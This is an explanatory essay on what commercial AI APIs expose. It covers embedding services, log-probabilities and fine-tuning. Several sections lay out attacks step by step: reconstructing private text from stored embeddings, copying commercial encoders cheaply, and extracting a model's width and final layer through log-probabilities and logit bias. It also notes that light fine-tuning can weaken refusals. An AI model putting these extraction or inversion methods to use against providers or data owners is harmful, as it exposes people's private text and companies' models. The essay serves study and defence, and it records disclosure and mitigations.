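The vectors from Cohere's embedding service did not show what happened inside a model that wrote text, because its representation models were already separate from its generation models in 2021 and had different training data. Sastry's presentation of embeddings as a modest step towards exposing a model's internals, with the raw weights further along the same path, is therefore misleading about this service. The two kinds of model are still clearly separate. Command A+, a text generator from 2026, has 218 billion weights, according to Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter* and the earlier release notes below it, while Embed 5 Pro has about 2.4 billion.

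Some encoders are more closely related to a generator. Google's newest one builds on the architecture of its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google unifies text, image, video, and audio in a single vector space*. But developers who turn a generator into an encoder train it further, which changes its weights, and pooling then merges the results for all the tokens.

The endpoint doesn't reveal much about the encoder either. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) got only one final vector per text from Cohere's and OpenAI's encoders, and no activations from earlier blocks. Customers also can't change an activation partway through the computation and observe the effect. Researchers who want to know how a generator arrives at its answers need a different service that gives access to the generator's own activations.

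### What users gain, and what the provider can't see

Embeddings are good for jobs that generated text does badly, such as searching a million documents. With only a text generator, a company would have to feed it the documents again for every question. With an encoder, the company embeds them once, and each search then takes one short request to the provider and many multiplications on the company's own computers.

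An embedding can't be a phishing email or instructions for making a weapon, so OpenAI's main reason for reviewing GPT-3 applications before launch doesn't apply to an embedding endpoint. Cohere still had usage guidelines and could revoke access for users who broke them.

Embeddings can still be used for harm. A government could embed millions of private messages and pick out those closest to a few examples of dissent. The provider would find this hard to notice, because it would receive only the messages, without instructions, and the sorting would happen elsewhere. With a text generator, the government would have to describe the task in the prompt.

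### Recovering the text from its vector

Many companies store embeddings in a vector database, sometimes on another firm's servers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can recover text from such vectors, which some have assumed are safe to hand over because nobody can read them. The attacker has somebody else's vector and can send texts to the encoder that made it, as any paying customer can.

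The attacker first embeds millions of public texts and trains a model to guess a text from its vector. These guesses are close in meaning but almost never exact. A second model then takes the target vector, the current guess, the vector of that guess and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats the process, up to 50 times. In the strongest version, the attacker follows several candidates at once and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target.

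An attack by Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from embeddings made with GTR, an open-weight encoder. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder, the figure was 60.9 per cent for passages of about 32 tokens. It fell to 8 per cent for passages averaging 81 tokens, though the attack still found most of the words. Morris and colleagues also tried 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which invented names replaced the real ones. They recovered 89 per cent of the full names and 26 per cent of the extracts exactly.

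Short texts are so exposed because their vectors have far more space than they need. GTR's vector has 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at four bytes each. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so any 32-token text fits into 480 bits, about a fiftieth of the vector. A full-length Embed 5 vector for a 128,000-token document has about half a bit per token, which is too little to determine the wording of ordinary prose. But companies usually cut long documents into short passages before embedding them, so that a search can find the right paragraph, and these passages are short enough for the attack to work.

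Embeddings from newer commercial encoders also leak text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used the same method with at most five rounds of correction on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
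| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health figures come from questions people might put to a chatbot, not from patient records, and many of the questions may have followed a formula such as "What are the symptoms of...". The attacker's model could have predicted part of that wording without any vector, and Elaasar and Lopes had no control test to measure how much. They also trained each attack only once. Their figures are lower than those from 2023, but the texts and the number of rounds were different, so the drop doesn't show that encoders have become safer.

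The 2023 method requires a new attack model for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that removes this requirement and uses fewer queries, though it is designed to recover the key meaning rather than every word. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a similar method, Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes sentences and the attacker learns, query by query, how to score them against the stolen vector.

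All of these attackers can query the encoder. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered a thief who has a stolen database of vectors and doesn't know which encoder made them. The thief's own encoder would give the same texts quite different vectors. But if both encoders arrange meanings in roughly the same pattern, the thief may be able to learn a translation from one set of vectors to the other without any text that appears in both.

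Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two encoders, with each set made from different texts. The training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from the target encoder's real vectors. It also requires a vector translated there and back to return to where it started, and it preserves the similarities between vectors. For many pairs of encoders, more than 90 per cent of translated vectors were closer to the right target than to any of some 8,000 others. Medical records were harder, and for some pairs the success rate was as low as 1 per cent.

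They then tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. With the best pair of encoders, another language model judged that 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, a much lower standard than exact recovery. An email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as something about an employee's complaint to the public. The method also needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, the success rate was 81 per cent with 50,000 vectors and 1 per cent with 10,000. The encoders were all open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on Cohere's or OpenAI's.

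Inversion is a risk to the customer and to the people its texts describe. The provider learns nothing new from the vector, because it already received the text in order to embed it. The provider also can't do much to prevent the attack, since an attacker who embeds millions of texts looks like a customer with a large archive. Customers can add random noise to their stored vectors, though this makes search somewhat worse. Attackers can respond by training a model to remove the noise before reconstructing the text, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes. It is safer to protect vectors as carefully as the texts they came from, as Morris and colleagues recommended.

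### Copying the encoder

The provider worries instead that a customer may use the vectors to train a rival encoder. This is distillation again, but each reply contains 1,024 or more numbers rather than a few words, and the student model can learn to match them directly.

Tamber and colleagues copied Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large in this way. They collected vectors for about 9 million web passages and search queries, paying Cohere $68 and OpenAI $88. Their students were versions of BERT, a small open-weight model from Google, trained to produce vectors that point in the same direction as the original's. Training the larger student took 268 hours on one rented processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total. The table shows how well the originals and the larger copies ranked search results, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

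| Encoder | Similar texts to the training data: original | Copy | Other subjects: original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 71.1 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 71.7 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

Cohere's encoder was easier to copy. A smaller student trained on 100,000 texts, whose vectors cost less than a dollar, scored 67.5 on the first test. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder is a version of BERT, because the company had published a BERT-type tokenizer. If so, the student and the teacher had nearly the same starting point. Cohere had also published vectors for the passages used in training, so a copier could have got much of the data for free.

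It's not obvious how much someone gains by copying a commercial encoder. Tamber and colleagues note that other researchers had trained a BERT model to about the same standard as the two commercial encoders without copying another model. Free encoders have improved since. Microsoft's Harrier, which anyone may download and use commercially, ranked first on a multilingual benchmark, ahead of Google's commercial gemini-embedding-001, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*.

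Unlike an unrelated encoder, a copy can work with vectors the original has already made. When the larger copy embedded the queries and Cohere's encoder embedded the documents, the score on other subjects was 51.9, close to Cohere's own 52.8. A customer could therefore pay Cohere once to embed an archive, then search it without paying again. A spammer could use the copy to find wording that would raise a page's ranking in a search engine that uses the original.

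Providers could respond with watermarks. In the scheme from *RegionMarker* (2025), the provider slightly alters the vectors of texts whose meaning falls in certain secret regions. An encoder trained on those vectors learns to reproduce the alteration, and the provider can later test a suspicious service for it. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, and a copier may try to remove it. The test could also flag a service that copied nothing, because ordinary vectors can lie close to a region's secret target by coincidence, according to *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026).

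### When the provider retires the encoder

When a text-only API retires a model, customers can send the same prompts to its successor and check whether the replies are still good enough. An embedding customer has an archive of vectors that only work with one encoder. On 4 April 2026 Cohere shut down its second generation of encoders, and requests to them now fail, according to Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026). Customers who had kept their old vectors could still compare them with each other, but they could no longer embed new queries to search them. Embedding those queries with a newer encoder would have produced meaningless similarities.

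The remedy is to embed everything again. The fee is usually small. At the price of Embed 5 Fast, 10 million passages of 200 tokens each would cost $160. The other work involved costs more. Oracle's *Cohere Embed 4*, a guide for customers who use Cohere's models through Oracle's cloud, recommends creating a new index and using longer vectors when moving from Embed 3 to Embed 4. The customer also has to retrain any classifiers built on the old vectors and reset any thresholds, such as the similarity above which two documents count as duplicates.

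Cohere has reduced the problem within one generation of models. Embed 5 Pro and Fast produce compatible vectors, so a customer can embed an archive with Pro and the queries with the cheaper Fast. Cohere's Rerank models, which put search results in order, avoid the problem because they process the original text during the search.

Re-embedding also requires the original text, so a company that kept only the vectors, hoping to protect people's privacy, can't do it. It could try to translate the old vectors or reconstruct the texts, using the same techniques as someone who had stolen the vectors and with the same errors. Customers can avoid having a provider retire their encoder by choosing an open-weight one such as Harrier, because nobody else can switch off a copy on their own computers. They then have to run the model themselves, and its versions range from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

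## Token probabilities: offered, exploited and cut back

Unlike an embedding service, an API that returns log-probabilities shows the result of the step in which a text generator chooses its next token. For each token in the reply, the user gets the logarithm of its probability and, on request, the same figure for a few of the most likely alternatives. The limit was five alternatives per token in OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), and OpenAI later raised it to 20.

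In one example from the guide, GPT-4o mini sorts headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model's first choice was "Art", with a log-probability of −0.028, and its second was "Sports", with −4.278. Raising e to these powers gives probabilities of 97 per cent and 1.4 per cent. For a headline about a mayor's transport plan, the probability of "Politics" was 100 per cent after rounding. With text-only access, the user would have received one word for each headline and no sign that the tennis story was less clear-cut.

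The log-probabilities of a reply's tokens also add up to the log-probability of the whole reply. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their log-probabilities sum to −1.02, and e to that power is 0.36, the reply's probability. Longer replies tend to have lower totals, so people usually compare the average per token. A related measure, perplexity, is e to the power of minus that average. Here it is 1.4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens each time.

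### Thresholds, grades and steadier scores

Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini API in July 2025. Its launch post, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), gives the example of a restaurant review whose writer wasn't sure about liking the place, which Gemini labelled "Neutral" with a probability of 98 per cent. A business could accept every label above 90 per cent and have a person check the rest, or have a person check only those where the top two labels have close probabilities. Dong also wrote that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box", which is an overstatement, because log-probabilities give the likelihood of each word but don't reveal the computation that produced it.

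Many researchers and companies now use one language model to grade the output of another. A judge model that rates summaries from 1 to 5 tends to give the same few whole numbers. G-Eval, a method from 2023, gets finer grades by weighting each rating by its probability. If the judge gives a summary a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the summary's grade is 3.9. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the grade is 4.3. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, so the text alone would usually show no difference.

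Probabilities also remove some of the random variation in benchmark scores. If a model has a two-in-three chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and answers each one once, its score will typically be about 5 points above or below 67. Averaging the probabilities of the right answers gives 67 every time.

This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model gives it straight away. If the model writes out its working first, the probability of the final letter depends on the working it happened to produce. Once the working has led to C, the probability of C is close to 1, even if another attempt would have ended with B.

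A high probability doesn't mean the answer is right. OpenAI asked GPT-4o whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to say which concepts she built with Charles Babbage. The article only partly covered the question, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.6 per cent.

### Noticing a silent change

Customers who get only text have trouble telling whether a provider has changed the model behind a name. Suppose the provider of the four-token model alters it slightly, so that C's logit for some prompt falls from 3 to 2.9 and its probability from 0.66 to 0.63. A user who counts letters would need about 3,500 replies from each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. A user who gets log-probabilities needs only one request before the change and one after it, because C's log-probability falls from −0.42 to −0.46 and the other three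 each rise by 0.06.

Log-probabilities from a real server vary a little even between identical requests, so a single comparison could mislead. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore compared averages in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It does this several times in each of two periods, averages each token's log-probabilities by period, and measures the difference between the two sets of averages. It then repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two random groups. If the shuffled groups almost never differ as much as the two periods did, the model has probably changed.

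To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They measured how often each detection method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. Their method did so 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for asking the model 100 algebra questions and 67 per cent for comparing the wording of longer replies.

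The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which means training on one example. But none of the three methods did well with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with longer replies and $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect fixed weights to behave the same from month to month. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

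No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or processors, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one to the tokenizer. But the researchers set a very high threshold for reporting a change, so they may have missed small ones.

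The method also requires a provider that returns log-probabilities, and most don't. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, listed 813 endpoints at the time. Of the 710 that answered a test request, 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities. These included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

### Why the scores reveal the model's width

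The numbers that help users check on a provider also reveal how it built the model. In the four-token model, the logits for A, B, C and D are always a, b, a + b and −a, so the first two determine the other two.

A user who has never seen the output matrix can discover this by collecting logits. Suppose one prompt gives (1, 2, 3, −1), another gives (2, −1, 1, −2), and a third gives (4, 3, 7, −4), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every later prompt will also give some combination of the first two lists. The rank of a collection of vectors is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is also the model's width, the number of entries in its last activation vector.

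The same argument works for a real model. Call the width d, so the output matrix W has d columns. If a user collects the logits for many prompts and puts them side by side in a table Q, then Q = W · H, where H contains the last activation vector for each prompt. A product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than either of them, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d. It is exactly d if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, each prompt produces 32,000 logits, but after 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts, every new list of logits is a linear combination of the earlier ones.

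Rounding errors complicate the count because they make every list slightly independent of the others. The standard remedy is singular value decomposition, which finds the separate directions in which the lists vary and measures how much they vary in each. Real directions have large values and those created by rounding have tiny ones, so the user counts the values before the sharpest drop.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models whose widths they knew. The count was off by at most one for five of them. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they counted 2,047 because the model's last normalization step removes one direction. For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions.

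APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits. The two differ by a constant, 3.42 in the earlier example, which changes from prompt to prompt. These constants add an extra direction, so a user who didn't correct for them would count a width of 3.

Choosing one token as a reference and subtracting its log-probability from all the others cancels the constant, which is in both figures. With A as the reference, the differences for B, C and D are b − a, b and −2a. B's difference always equals C's plus half of D's, so the rank is 2 again. The user never learns the common level of the logits, but doesn't need it to find the width.

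### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI's API returned at most five log-probabilities per token, far too few for this calculation. But customers could also use logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, and by combining the two features they could work out the scores for the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. The costs in the table are the API fees they paid or would have paid.

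| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published their own estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. Nearly 6,000 sets of outputs gave them a raw figure of 4,600 to 4,650. They argued that faulty outputs could only have increased it and that the true width was probably 4,096, a power of two. Known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they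 guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. Outsiders can't check the width estimate without the figure that OpenAI confirmed privately.

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the output matrix W, up to a linear transformation. The logits are the product of W and the activation vector, and different pairs can have the same product. In the four-token model, the developer could double the first number in every activation vector and halve the first column of W. A's row would become (0.5, 0), C's would become (0.5, 1), and every logit would stay the same. A user who sees only the logits therefore can't tell which version the developer has.

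Some of this ambiguity can be removed because modern models rescale the last activation vector to a fixed length. All such vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that the shape of this ellipsoid determines W except for a rotation. Nobody can determine the rotation from logits, because rotating the vectors and W together leaves every logit unchanged.

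The attack did not recover the rest of the model. It relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the layers before it also contain nonlinear operations. Carlini and colleagues wrote that even one such operation would break the attack, so extending it directly to the whole model probably wouldn't work.

Khilar thinks the obstacle is more basic, because no method can recover weights that don't affect the outputs. In a small artificial network, Khilar showed that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. The network was very simple, though, and Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar result for realistic models.

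This attack is good evidence for Sastry's concern that exposing more of a model makes theft easier. Outsiders used two minor features of a commercial API to calculate some of the model's secret weights cheaply. But they recovered only one layer, which can't generate text by itself. The width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and the matrix might help with later attacks. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. Distillation, which needs only text, seems the larger commercial threat.

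### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues had the basic idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected providers that December and gave them 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. This made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

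The fix inconvenienced honest users only slightly, since most need only one of the two features at a time. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts. That change took away more, because researchers could no longer submit a text of their choice and get its probability under the model. They could still get log-probabilities for text the model generated.

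Providers could also add random noise to the scores, though this would make them less accurate for everyone who relies on them. Khilar's experiments suggest that noise would protect the matrix better than the width. The small network's width of 64 was still clear when the noise was about as large as the logits, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Another option is to disguise the width, as Carlini and colleagues did when they added meaningless extra directions to GPT-2 Small so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

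### Where log-probabilities are still available

Providers have since cut back access to token probabilities much further than the 2024 fix required. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists the maximum number of alternatives per token that recent closed models return.

| Model | Released | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | none |
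| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5, depending on settings |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5, depending on settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | none |
| All Claude models | – | none |

Developers have reported less consistent behavior than the table suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence figures for labels reported that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever the API had to return its answer in a fixed format, which most software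 needs for labels.

Google seems to have withdrawn log-probabilities later than the release dates in the table suggest. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* wrote that they had worked on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, then suddenly stopped. One said they then stopped on Gemini 2.5 as well, but another developer later found them working on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

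OpenAI's newer models also restrict access to log-probabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model would not support log-probabilities or custom temperatures. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason.

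OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, still lists options for returning up to 20 alternatives per token and for setting logit bias, with a warning that support differs between models. The page's example uses GPT-6.2 Astra and has an empty field for log-probabilities, but the request doesn't ask for any, so the example doesn't show whether the model can return them.

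### Reasons given and reasons guessed

Only the 2024 change has a well-documented reason. Carlini and colleagues had shown both companies how to extract part of their models. For the later withdrawals, the companies have stated a rule but not the reason for it. OpenAI's API returns an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the lack of log-probabilities was a bug or deliberate. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

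Fear of extraction doesn't fit the timing of the cutbacks well. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with 20 alternatives per token more than a year after it had fixed the weakness, and Google launched log-probabilities for Gemini three months later. Fear of distillation fits somewhat better, since log-probabilities give a copier more information per reply and providers have complained more about copying since 2025.

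There may also be a technical reason. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons before answering, and a final answer's log-probability is less informative when it follows long hidden reasoning. That would explain why OpenAI saw little value in returning log-probabilities for reasoning models, but not why Google removed them from models where customers were already using them.

Some developers suspect that OpenAI limits access to log-probabilities to avoid embarrassment. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a forum user pointed out that log-probabilities show how much a model's output varies between identical requests, and suggested that they make it easier to discover things OpenAI would rather keep quiet. The user doubted that OpenAI would ever add them to its then-new Responses API, but it later did, which is weak evidence against the theory.

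### Asking the model how sure it is

Users who have lost access to log-probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence in words. Researchers used to advise against this, because models overstated their confidence and favoured round numbers. Hsiao found this advice out of date for some grading tasks. Hsiao has the judge model answer "True" or "False" to a question such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and add a confidence from 0 to 100. In the prompt, Hsiao warns the model that it has been overconfident in the past and tells it to argue for both answers before deciding.

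On a set of fact-checking tasks, these two additions reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 12.7 to 9.1 for GPT-5.4. They also lowered the accuracy of older models by 1.8 points on average and raised that of newer ones by 0.7.

Hsiao could compare stated confidence directly with log-probabilities only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because no other leading family had returned log-probabilities across several releases. The models rated summaries that human experts had also rated. With the two older models, G-Eval's probability-weighted grades agreed more closely with the experts than stated confidence did on the more subjective questions, such as whether a summary was relevant, but with the two newer models stated confidence agreed more closely. Its agreement with the experts also rose with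 each newer model, while G-Eval's went up and down.

This is a narrow basis for dropping log-probabilities, because it covers only four models from one company and one kind of task. Hsiao did not test tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, or comparisons between two candidate replies. The comparison with G-Eval is also slightly uneven, since the judge argued both sides before stating its confidence and G-Eval's judge did not. But a plainer prompt without the debate also improved with each generation, so the debate can't be the whole explanation.

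A stated confidence also doesn't show which words the model nearly chose, so it doesn't help with autocomplete, and it can't be used to calculate a reply's perplexity. It is especially unsuitable for detecting silent changes, because the model samples "85" at random, as it does other text. A small change to the weights might make "85" slightly less likely, and a user would again need thousands of replies to notice.

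Customers of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore have to monitor their model with benchmark questions or long replies. This costs a few hundred dollars a year for one model, which is affordable. But checking 189 endpoints every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would cost about $63,000 a year with the algebra questions at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $26 with log-probabilities.

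## Fine-tuning through an API: changing a model without seeing it

Log-probabilities only give customers information about a model, while a fine-tuning API lets them change it. The customer uploads examples of good replies, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. The customer can then send requests to that version but never gets a copy. Sastry's warning about exposing a model's internals doesn't quite fit this kind of access, because the customer changes the internals without seeing them.

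OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps. The customer chooses a base model and prepares a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the reply the model should give. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good examples and rethinking the task if they make no difference. Training then works as it does in distillation. The guide's sample job makes ten passes through a tiny file and takes about 15 minutes. When the job finishes, the customer gets a new model name to use in later requests.

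The job record lists the number of passes, the number of examples per adjustment and a multiplier for the size of the adjustments, but not which weights changed. When fine-tuning changed C's row in the four-token model from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a customer would have noticed only that B had become the most common reply.

OpenAI saves the model after each of the last three passes and can report its average penalty on examples the customer kept out of training. One such penalty in the guide is 0.134, which corresponds to a typical probability of 87 per cent per token. This gives customers a little read access, because they can get an average probability for texts they choose, but not the token-by-token figures that OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

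### Low-rank adapters

If a provider trained all the weights for every customer, it would have to store a full copy of the model for each one. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for 1,000 customers would take up 14 terabytes. The provider would also have to keep loading different copies as requests came in.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V, which together form an adapter. For an input x, the model computes Wx + U(Vx) instead of Wx, and training adjusts only U and V. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, U has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and V has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W.

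The product UV is as large as W, but its rank can't be higher than 8, so an adapter can make only fairly simple changes. The change to C's row needs only a rank of 1. It subtracts 2 from one number in the output matrix, which an adapter can express as the column (0, 0, 1, 0) times the row (0, −2). When h = (1, 2), multiplying the row by h gives 0 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −4. The column adds this only to C's logit, which falls from 3 to −1, as before. The adapter has six numbers, compared with eight in the output matrix, and the reduction is much greater for large matrices.

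If each adapter is 0.4 per cent of the size of the 7-billion-weight model, 1,000 of them take up about 56 gigabytes. The provider can keep one copy of the model in memory and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. Several customers' training runs can also share the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that it fine-tunes them with LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab and Baseten, which offer training for open-weight models, also use LoRA. OpenAI's guide says that the company uses customers' examples to update the model's weights, but doesn't say whether it updates all the weights or trains an adapter. OpenAI may well use adapters, since Microsoft does for some of the same models.

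### What customers and researchers gain

Customers who put examples in a prompt pay to send them with every request, whereas fine-tuning trains the model on them once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced the service in August 2023, early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90 per cent. Customers could also train the model to always answer in German, return data in a fixed format or keep to a company's tone. OpenAI's *Model optimization* adds that they can train on confidential examples without including them in every request.

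Shorter prompts saved less money than their length suggests, because the fine-tuned model cost more per token. Training it with three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens cost only $2.40, but using it cost $12 per million tokens of prompt and $16 per million tokens of reply. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the ordinary model's prices as $1.50 and $2. A 2,000-token prompt cost 0.30 cents with the ordinary model, and a 200-token prompt cost 0.24 cents with the fine-tuned one. The higher price of replies cancelled that saving if the reply was longer than about 43 tokens.

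Customers could save more by using a small fine-tuned model instead of a large one. OpenAI said that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. Its current guide suggests distilling GPT-4.1 into GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI has little reason to object, because the smaller model stays on its servers and the customer pays to use it.

Fine-tuning lets researchers run experiments that they can't run by prompting. If a model does badly at a task, they can train it on a few dozen examples and see whether it improves quickly, which would suggest that it already had most of the ability. They can also give a model a flaw and test whether an auditing method finds it. A service like OpenAI's lets them do this to a commercial model, but they can judge the result only by the model's replies, so they can't find out how the training produced the flaw.

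### Checks on the data and the model

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it screened customers' training data with its ordinary content filter and a second system based on GPT-4. OpenAI now also tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If the model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed.

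Microsoft also checks both the data and the finished model. It doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data.

These checks are automatic, so they are probably much quicker than the reviews GPT-3 applications once had to pass, but they sometimes go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the tests after training on the same data as one that had passed. OpenAI changed its system to prevent this, and told customers with rejected jobs that they might have to wait a day or two to try again.

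Some customers also have good reasons to train on unpleasant text, for example to build a filter for violent threats. They can't tell in advance whether their model will pass, because OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds.

The tests can't cover everything a customer might train a model to do, and OpenAI advises customers to also run their own. But a model that passes by mistake is still on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can monitor its use and shut it down, whereas someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without any checks.

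### OpenAI winds down its service

OpenAI first offered fine-tuning for its GPT-3 models. In August 2023 it replaced that service with one that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, and announced that the old service would close on 4 January 2024. Customers would have to train new models, because every model they had trained with the old service would stop working that day.

OpenAI later wrote that thousands of organisations had used its fine-tuning service to train hundreds of thousands of models. It extended the service to models in the GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. It also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses graded replies, for the reasoning model o4-mini.

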